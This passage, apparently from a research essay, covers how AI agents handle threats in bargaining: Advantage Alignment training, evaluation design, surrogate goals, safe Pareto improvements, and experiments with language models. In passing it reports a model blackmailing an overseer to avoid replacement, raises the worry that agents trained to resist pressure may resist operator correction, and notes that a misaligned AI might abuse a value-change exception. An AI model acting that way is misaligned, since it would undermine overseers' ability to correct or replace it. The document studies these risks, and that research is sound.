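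The M-FOS agents practised roughly this way. They started against ordinary learners, gradually moved on to playing each other, and ended up mostly playing tit-for-tat. The variety of opponents matters too. When Weis and colleagues trained agents only against another learner, both ended up always defecting. Practice also risks producing agents like LOLA, which do well against anyone who gives way but badly against each other.

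### Cooperating without being exploited

A more developed approach is to train agents to return good treatment and withhold it from those who take advantage. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better things turned out after it than they usually do from that point. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment instead uses, apart from some discounting,

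*A* + *βBS*,

where *A* is the action's advantage for the agent and *B* its advantage for the other side. *S* is the total of the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting more, and *β* sets how much the extra term matters.

Suppose sharing leaves the agent worse off by 3 and the other side better off by 2, and *β* is 1. If the agent has been doing well, with *S* at 4, the total is −3 + 8 = 5, and training makes sharing more likely. If it has been doing badly, with *S* at −4, the total is −3 − 8 = −11, and training makes sharing less likely.

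Piche and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5. In one of their games, two players repeatedly divide coins. Each round, the players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players send each other a message and then say how many coins they want. Over time, both do best if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

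Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning told the truth about their hands and then asked for everything. For comparison, the researchers trained cooperative agents by rewarding them for the two players' combined earnings.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| A cooperative agent and a greedy one | 17.5 | 50.6 |
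| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| An Advantage Alignment agent and a greedy one | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| An Advantage Alignment agent and a cooperative one | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and went back to cooperating when their opponents did. The researchers also froze these agents and trained new ones to beat them, but the new agents learned to cooperate. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, on a low reasoning setting, did worse in the same test. Its opponent learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and gave up coins.

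Instructing agents to play something like tit-for-tat was less effective, since it worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the negotiation games. Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. Training also requires knowing the other side's rewards, which a company would rarely know for a real competitor. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents a method with the same goals in which the agent learns only from its own reward.

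None of these games includes an explicit threat, and standing firm in them carries little penalty. Against a greedy opponent, an Advantage Alignment agent earns 8.7 more than a cooperative one, but in the worked example, an agent loses an extra 20 by standing firm against a committed threatener. An agent that has learned to protect its share of the coins may still give in to a threat when refusing means a loss.

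### Passing the decision to a human

An agent can also be denied the authority to concede, so that it has to pass every threat to a person. Its position is then like that of Schelling's company agent, whose board can't meet for months. Rehearsing the threat on a copy of the model also becomes useless, since the model no longer decides whether to concede.

The person then needs a refusal policy too, and the hostage cases show how hard it is to keep to one once people know who the victims are. People also respond slowly, and Sonnet 3.6 gave Kyle only seven minutes. A threatener with many AI agents could send thousands of bluffs, until the people reading them stopped paying attention. Passing on only the most serious threats would give people fewer to read but give threateners a reason to exaggerate.

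### Why the two aims conflict

A developer could try to prevent threats by training an agent never to do anything that makes another party worse off. The cooperative agents in the coin game came fairly close to this and earned only 17.5 against greedy opponents. Training an agent to protect itself can also make it less considerate. The Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share from cooperative partners.

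Firmness has the opposite problem. A developer that makes its agent a little firmer than everyone else's may do well, and it can defend the choice as protecting its customers from being pushed around. But if its competitors do the same, the agents crash. With the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used for the game of chicken, going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 1% of the time.

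Part of the conflict disappears if training separates refusing from punishing. An agent that refuses to concede to a threat does not also have to hurt the threatener. For example, a purchasing agent could learn to stop buying from a supplier that extorts it, if doing so is in its principal's interest, but never to leak the supplier's files in revenge.

A target that gives up retaliation has to refuse threats more reliably to get the same protection. A credible promise of retaliation, like the button that let Bob destroy Alice's money, raises how likely the target must be to comply before a threat is worth making.

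Training an agent to resist pressure could also make it resist correction. It might, for example, treat an operator's demand to explain its activity log as extortion. The model trained on advice refused to blackmail Kyle and accepted its own replacement for much the same reason, so an agent can learn both behaviors. A developer might extend that training with examples in which users ask how to answer an extortionist, a tough negotiator or a safety inspector, and have the model explain why the answers differ. This seems more promising than a longer list of forbidden concessions, though it would need testing.

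### Testing for both

An evaluation that used only one kind of opponent could easily favour the wrong agent. The cooperative agents had the best scores in the coin game when they played each other, and LOLA did very well at chicken against other agents but not against itself. An agent should therefore face copies of itself, soft opponents, greedy ones and an opponent trained to exploit it. Training that last opponent takes a lot of compute, but GPT-OSS-120B's weakness only became clear after about 50 training steps. Developers also need to test each finished model, since the same method can produce both reciprocal and greedy agents.

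To measure threats, the evaluation should create situations in which a threat would be advantageous, with and without an order from the principal to make one. It should count explicit threats, hints, and extortion that the agent carries out through its pattern of play without stating a demand. It should also record whether the agent punishes a refusal and whether it leaves a target alone after the target complies.

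To measure yielding, researchers can vary how likely the threatener is to carry out the threat. They also need comparison cases that have the same stakes but aren't threats, such as a real warning, a hard but ordinary offer and a legitimate correction. Without these, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The score should also include both sides' losses, since two agents that each follow their rules may still destroy a deal that both principals wanted.

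Some of the test situations should be unlike anything in the agent's training, and the threats should arrive during real tasks, for the reason the Mythos 5 replays showed. Finally, an agent may commit too early. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial work on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off. An agent trained to stand firm might be especially prone to this, and a test that ends after one negotiation would miss it.

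## Can threats be redirected to something harmless?

When an agent refuses a threat, its principal may still suffer the threatened harm. A surrogate goal could prevent that harm without changing how readily the agent gives in to threats. It is an extra goal that the agent defends as strongly as its principal's real interests, but the principal loses nothing if someone thwarts it. The surrogate goal is meant to draw threats away from those real interests.

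According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with something similar. Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* introduced the name "surrogate goals". In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out that threat, she stays alive.

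People can't easily adopt goals like this, though Baumann suggests that strong reactions to flag burning might be a human example. A developer could give an AI agent such a goal from the start.

### What changes in the worked example

Suppose the target in the worked example is an AI agent that concedes to 60% of threats. Its developer now makes it respond exactly the same way when someone threatens to burn $10,000 of their own money as when someone threatens to spend $10,000 on inflicting the harm of 50.

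| Outcome | Ordinary threat: principal, threatener | Threat to burn money: principal, threatener |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent concedes (60%) | −30, +30 | −30, +30 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | −50, −10 | 0, −10 |
| Average | −38, +14 | −18, +14 |

The principal's average loss falls from 38 to 18, and the threatener's prospects do not change. The remaining 18 comes from conceding, and a malicious threatener still grows richer, so Baumann suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. In the earlier example where five of ten parties threatened a known refuser anyway, redirecting the threats from the two that had misread it would cut the refuser's average loss from 25 to 15.

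A threatener that gains 14 either way has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. The developer can give it a reason by making the agent take the burning of $9,000 as seriously as the harm. The threatener then gains 14.4 on average by threatening to burn money. This also makes threats slightly more attractive, since a committed threatener now needs a 23% chance of compliance instead of 25%.

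An agent can redirect threats to something harmless without wanting anything new. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes "concession-equivalent" policies, under which an agent is as likely to concede to a harmless threat as to an equally credible real one that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. A surrogate goal is one way to produce such a policy.

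Redirection works only for harm that the threatener would inflict for leverage. A thief who wants the money itself gains nothing by burning some of it, and a threatener who enjoys hurting the target will prefer the real harm to a harmless substitute.

### Choosing a surrogate goal

A badly chosen surrogate goal could distract an agent from its work. For example, an agent that hates seeing money burned might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because such spheres hardly ever occur. A goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat would be more elegant, but the agent would have to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann expects to be hard.

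The surrogate goal should also be hard to threaten together with the real one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even if it were to prevent the sphere, he might threaten both to make the sphere and to kill her if he wanted the largest possible threat. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no limit on how bad the outcome can be, such as one where a bigger sphere is worse, so that Bob can make a larger threat without also threatening to kill her.

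Surrogate goals may also fail when several agents have overlapping interests. Alice's relatives want her to live too, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one person, and Bob may go back to threatening Alice's life. To prevent this, the relatives would need surrogate goals that overlap as much as their real ones do.

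Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to change its goals again. Once it cares about spheres, threats to make spheres are bad for it, so it may adopt another surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete the first. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, and that an updateless agent would not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as serious.

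### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used the term to generalize the idea behind surrogate goals. In their setting, each principal sends a representative to play a game and can't say how likely the representatives are to play it in any particular way. The principals may first give the representatives a different game, for example by changing which outcomes the representatives care about. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if, however the representatives play, every principal does at least as well as if the same representatives had played the original game.

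The phrase "however the representatives play" covers only representatives that never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

A game from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, shows how this works. Two players in a game of chicken can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but it never would, because swerving is always better for it. The players agree to replace the game with another in which they only write "dare" or "swerve" on paper:

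| | Both dare | One dares, the other swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original game | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Replacement | −2, −2 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The two players have committed in advance to actions and payments that depend on what they write. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. Otherwise both swerve. The average payoff from this draw is −2 each.

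Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In both games, a player should dare only if the other has less than a one in six chance of daring. Every outcome is also at least as good for both players as the one it replaces. The players could instead have avoided the crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But a player who was confident that the other would swerve would expect 5 from daring and refuse the coin toss. The new game is still at least as good for that player, whether or not the other swerves.

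Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players burn money, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger.

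### Simulated conflict

In DiGiovanni's second example of a safe Pareto improvement, agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining breaks down, they simulate a war and honour the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a simpler version. Two parties who would have fought over a territory hold a lottery for it instead, and each party's chance of winning the lottery equals the chance it would have had of winning the war.

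In the small bargaining model from the section on when threats succeed, a demand for 0.65 of the prize succeeded 62.5% of the time and otherwise led to a costly war with even odds, so the threatener averaged 0.556. For both sides to do better, the threatener has to promise to hold an even-odds lottery instead of fighting, and the target has to promise to accept the demand as often as before. The threatener's average then rises to 0.594, and the target avoids the cost of fighting.

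However, a target that expects only a lottery would refuse every time, because it gets 0.5 on average by refusing and 0.35 by accepting. The threatener would then also average 0.5 and would do better to threaten real war. Simulated conflict therefore works only if both sides keep bargaining as though war would still harm them.

### Experiments with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports what seem to be the first experiments on surrogate goals. It uses 101 scenarios written by GPT-4, then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to pay for damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a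 pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model being tested acts for the target and decides whether to give in.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. This would have made the test trivial, since a model that refuses every threat already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Other models gave in even to pointless threats, and strong models often gave in to these as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains few truly pointless threats. If a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the other character probably has some reason to mind.

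An agent that yields to anything phrased as a threat is easy to exploit, because a threatener needs neither the means to hurt it nor any knowledge of what its principal cares about. Such an agent would also seem to have a surrogate goal even if it had none. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore harmless or empty threats and to give in to highly effective ones. How often the models gave in reflects these instructions, so it is not evidence of how readily they would yield without them.

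The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model's instructions explain surrogate goals and ask it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would have answered the matching ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat in a new conversation, then responds to the rewritten version in a third.
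- **Three steps with trained translation.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations keep the model that makes the decision from getting the information that the threat is harmless, which might make it less likely to give in. When detection and rewriting work perfectly, the model will respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. They also trained it to respond to ordinary threats as usual and to refuse pointless ones. Training on GPT-3.5's own earlier answers worked better than training on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

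To measure how well the responses matched, the researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario. They estimated how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat afterwards, then squared the difference and averaged over scenarios. Small samples inflate this figure. A model that gives in to both threats half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025 by chance, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their results are slightly below zero.

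The results favoured fine-tuning and the three-step method:

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---:|
| Prompting, answer only | Much worse | More than 10% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

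The last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with cash inside. The three-step method did best here because, when it detects no surrogate threat, it gives the model the original text with no mention of surrogate goals.

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while prompting changed them considerably. The first two methods had at most a very small effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable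 answers.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may follow a long prompt much better, so the poor result for prompting may be out of date. The advantage of keeping the decision in a separate conversation should last longer, because it doesn't depend on the model ignoring information it has been given.

A more serious gap is that the experiments had no threateners. They show that a developer can make an agent respond to burning money almost as if it were real harm, but not that anyone would choose to burn money. Targets in real disputes also have more options than giving in or refusing. A target might answer a threat of negative advertising with advertising of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

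### Would threateners switch?

A threatener will aim at a surrogate goal only if it believes the agent has one. If the threatener in the worked example is 90% sure, it expects compliance 54% of the time instead of 60%, because an agent without a surrogate goal would ignore a threat to burn money. Threatening to burn $10,000 would then gain it 11.6 on average, less than the 14 it gets from an ordinary threat. To make up for this doubt, the agent would have to treat the burning of about $4,800 as equal to the harm. If the threatener is less than 78% sure, it will prefer the ordinary threat however little money it would have to burn.

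Observers usually learn what an agent values from its behaviour. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that this is a problem for surrogate goals, which are meant not to interfere with anything else. Bob can see that Alice wants to live because she looks both ways before crossing the road, but she never does anything about platinum spheres, so he has no similar evidence that she cares about them. She could convince him by spending some money on preventing spheres, but she would be wasting it.

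An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because only people who know about the goal can threaten it. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. If the announcement convinces no one, threateners will make ordinary threats as before, and the agent is no worse off as long as it still responds to those threats in the same way.

Advanced AI systems might be able to prove what their goals are. For now, the three-step method would be easier for a threatener to check than a fine-tuned model would be, because the threatener could read the instructions and the order of the steps. It would still have to trust that the method was in use.

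Threateners may also have information the target lacks. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a case where only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation. Suppose some threateners can inflict the harm for $5,000 and others only for $15,000, and the target concedes 30% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, only the first group makes threats. The table shows the principal's average loss per threatener, in thousands of dollars, if half of the threateners can inflict the harm for $5,000 and if only one in twenty can.

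| Amount burned that the agent treats as equal to the harm | Half can harm cheaply | One in twenty can |
|---|---:|---:|
| No surrogate goal | 22 | 2.2 |
| $10,000 | 26.5 | 10.8 |
| Just under $5,000 | 9 | 9 |

Setting the amount at $10,000, the average cost of the harm, is worse than doing nothing in both cases. Threateners who can do the harm cheaply still prefer to do so, while the others can now afford to make a threat. The lower amount redirects everyone, which helps a great deal if many threats would have been real but mostly invites new threats if few would have been. A developer would therefore need a rough idea of who might threaten its agent before choosing the amount.

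### Bargaining harder when nothing is at stake

A principal whose agent has a surrogate goal loses 30 when the agent concedes to a threat to burn money and nothing when it refuses, so the principal would prefer an agent that concedes to these threats less often. If the principal could secretly cut how often the agent concedes from 60% to 20%, its average loss would fall from 18 to 6, and the threatener would go from an average gain of 14 to an average loss of 2. A threatener who expects this will stick to ordinary threats.

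Vojta Kovarik's 2021 critique illustrates the problem with bandits who rob a caravan. If the bandits are armed, the caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting, so it gives in. If the two sides agree that the bandits will come unarmed and the caravan will respond as if they were armed, the caravan gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. Merchants then have an incentive to send caravans that resist, and bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons.

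This can happen without anyone cheating deliberately. If many companies use surrogate goals, those whose agents happen to be more stubborn will lose less money, and other companies will copy them. Kovarik thought such arrangements would work in some settings but might turn out to be a new description of things people already do informally, such as settling a quarrel with fists instead of knives.

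One answer is for the caravan to commit to giving in as often as it would have if unarmed robbery had never been an option, as well as treating the two kinds of threat equally. Kovarik accepted that this would solve the problem but could not see how people would make such a commitment, since a world without that option might differ in many other ways. An AI agent that controls all of its own later decisions might find it easier.

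Oesterheld replied that some existing arrangements come close. Two parties could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them as if the surrogate harm were real. A lawyer who loses pay when the other side burns money will ignore a client's private plea never to give in. But the client might still choose a more aggressive lawyer. Similarly, an AI developer might choose a tougher model because it knows that failed threats will do no harm.

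DiGiovanni describes two standards that the other side might insist on:

- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part in the arrangement.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part.

An agent might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the other side joins an arrangement for redirecting threats, but have chosen that figure because it expected any conflict to be harmless. If it had known the other side would stay out, it would have demanded 50%. Its demand satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If the other side does stay out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely.

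This is a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions. An agent that already cares about the burning money has something to lose when it chooses its demands. A developer that chooses the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, risks nothing by setting them high.

### When each side would want to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each side still has to want to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied whether each side would want to, using program games, in which each side submits a program that can read the other's. They used renegotiating programs, which first work out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful, such a program proposes something better for both, and it switches only if the other program proposes the same thing.

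For example, suppose one AI demands half the influence over a successor system, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it is refused. With renegotiation, they would make the same demands and still fight over them, but they could agree to fight without the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no side expects to lose by making its program willing to renegotiate, provided each side is certain the other won't punish this willingness. This central assumption means that if the two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other program must act as it would have against the original plan. Willingness to renegotiate then either changes nothing or leads to an outcome that is better for both. The conclusion that both sides will renegotiate requires a further assumption, that they choose to do so when they expect to do equally well either way.

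The two sides may still want different improvements, which leaves them with the same disagreement as before. Suppose two AI assistants have to find a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant could insist on its principal's favourite slot, then propose that slot again as the improvement.

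DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution in which each program lists several outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that appears on both. Each program can make its list depend on the other program, so it can add a modest fallback without losing a better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that neither side has a reason to leave out a fallback that gives each principal at least what it would get from its worst outcome without waste. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1 each, so the principals at least get to meet in slot 3.

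In the worked example, there are two outcomes without waste: the target keeps its money or hands it over. The fallback therefore guarantees the threatener at least 0 and the target at least −30, instead of the −10 and −50 that result from a clash. Under the fallback, the target does no better than it would by conceding, and the threatener does no better than it would by dropping its demand, so neither side should be tempted to hold out for it.

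The result for lists also assumes that a side that adds the fallback to its list is sure the other won't respond by removing outcomes the first side would have liked better. It further assumes that the two sides commit independently and at the same time, can read each other's programs exactly, and use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. Agreeing on that rule is more like choosing a common language than bargaining, because neither side cares which rule they use.

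### What the 2026 agenda leaves open

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda questions several of these assumptions. It is unclear how far the results hold if one agent commits first and hopes to influence the other. The assumed beliefs are also open to doubt. An agent that wanted to bargain harder against anyone willing to renegotiate would be ineligible for a fallback reserved for agents that don't. But it might be tougher with everyone who uses such arrangements, without looking closely at each opponent.

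Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in the fallback's current form. Any program can use it by renegotiating in the right format, however aggressively, so an aggressive program has little to lose. In the worked example, a threatener sure of getting at least 0 could make threats without risking the 10. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would solve this but has not yet confirmed it formally.

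Renegotiation also requires each side to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Surrogate goals might avoid this, because the other side would only have to check that the agent's goals had changed and that the agent was making all the decisions. It is unsettled whether that check is enough, and whether agents will need foreknowledge independence in addition to participation independence.

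DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements even if nobody prepares them to. The worry is that they, or the people in charge of them, will rule the option out too early. An AI that has irrevocably promised to answer every refusal with real harm can't switch to a simulated war. The Center tests whether models make such commitments, and these tests are also meant to show whether the models overlook harmless alternatives. In the Center's experience, which DiGiovanni calls anecdotal, current models reason poorly about the subject even with plenty of background.

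A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. If a developer forbade its AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to reach a human. But a misaligned AI might abuse the exception, or wrongly conclude that nobody was available. Giving the AI a surrogate goal before deployment would make the exception unnecessary, provided the developer could choose a suitable goal without knowing what threats the AI would face.
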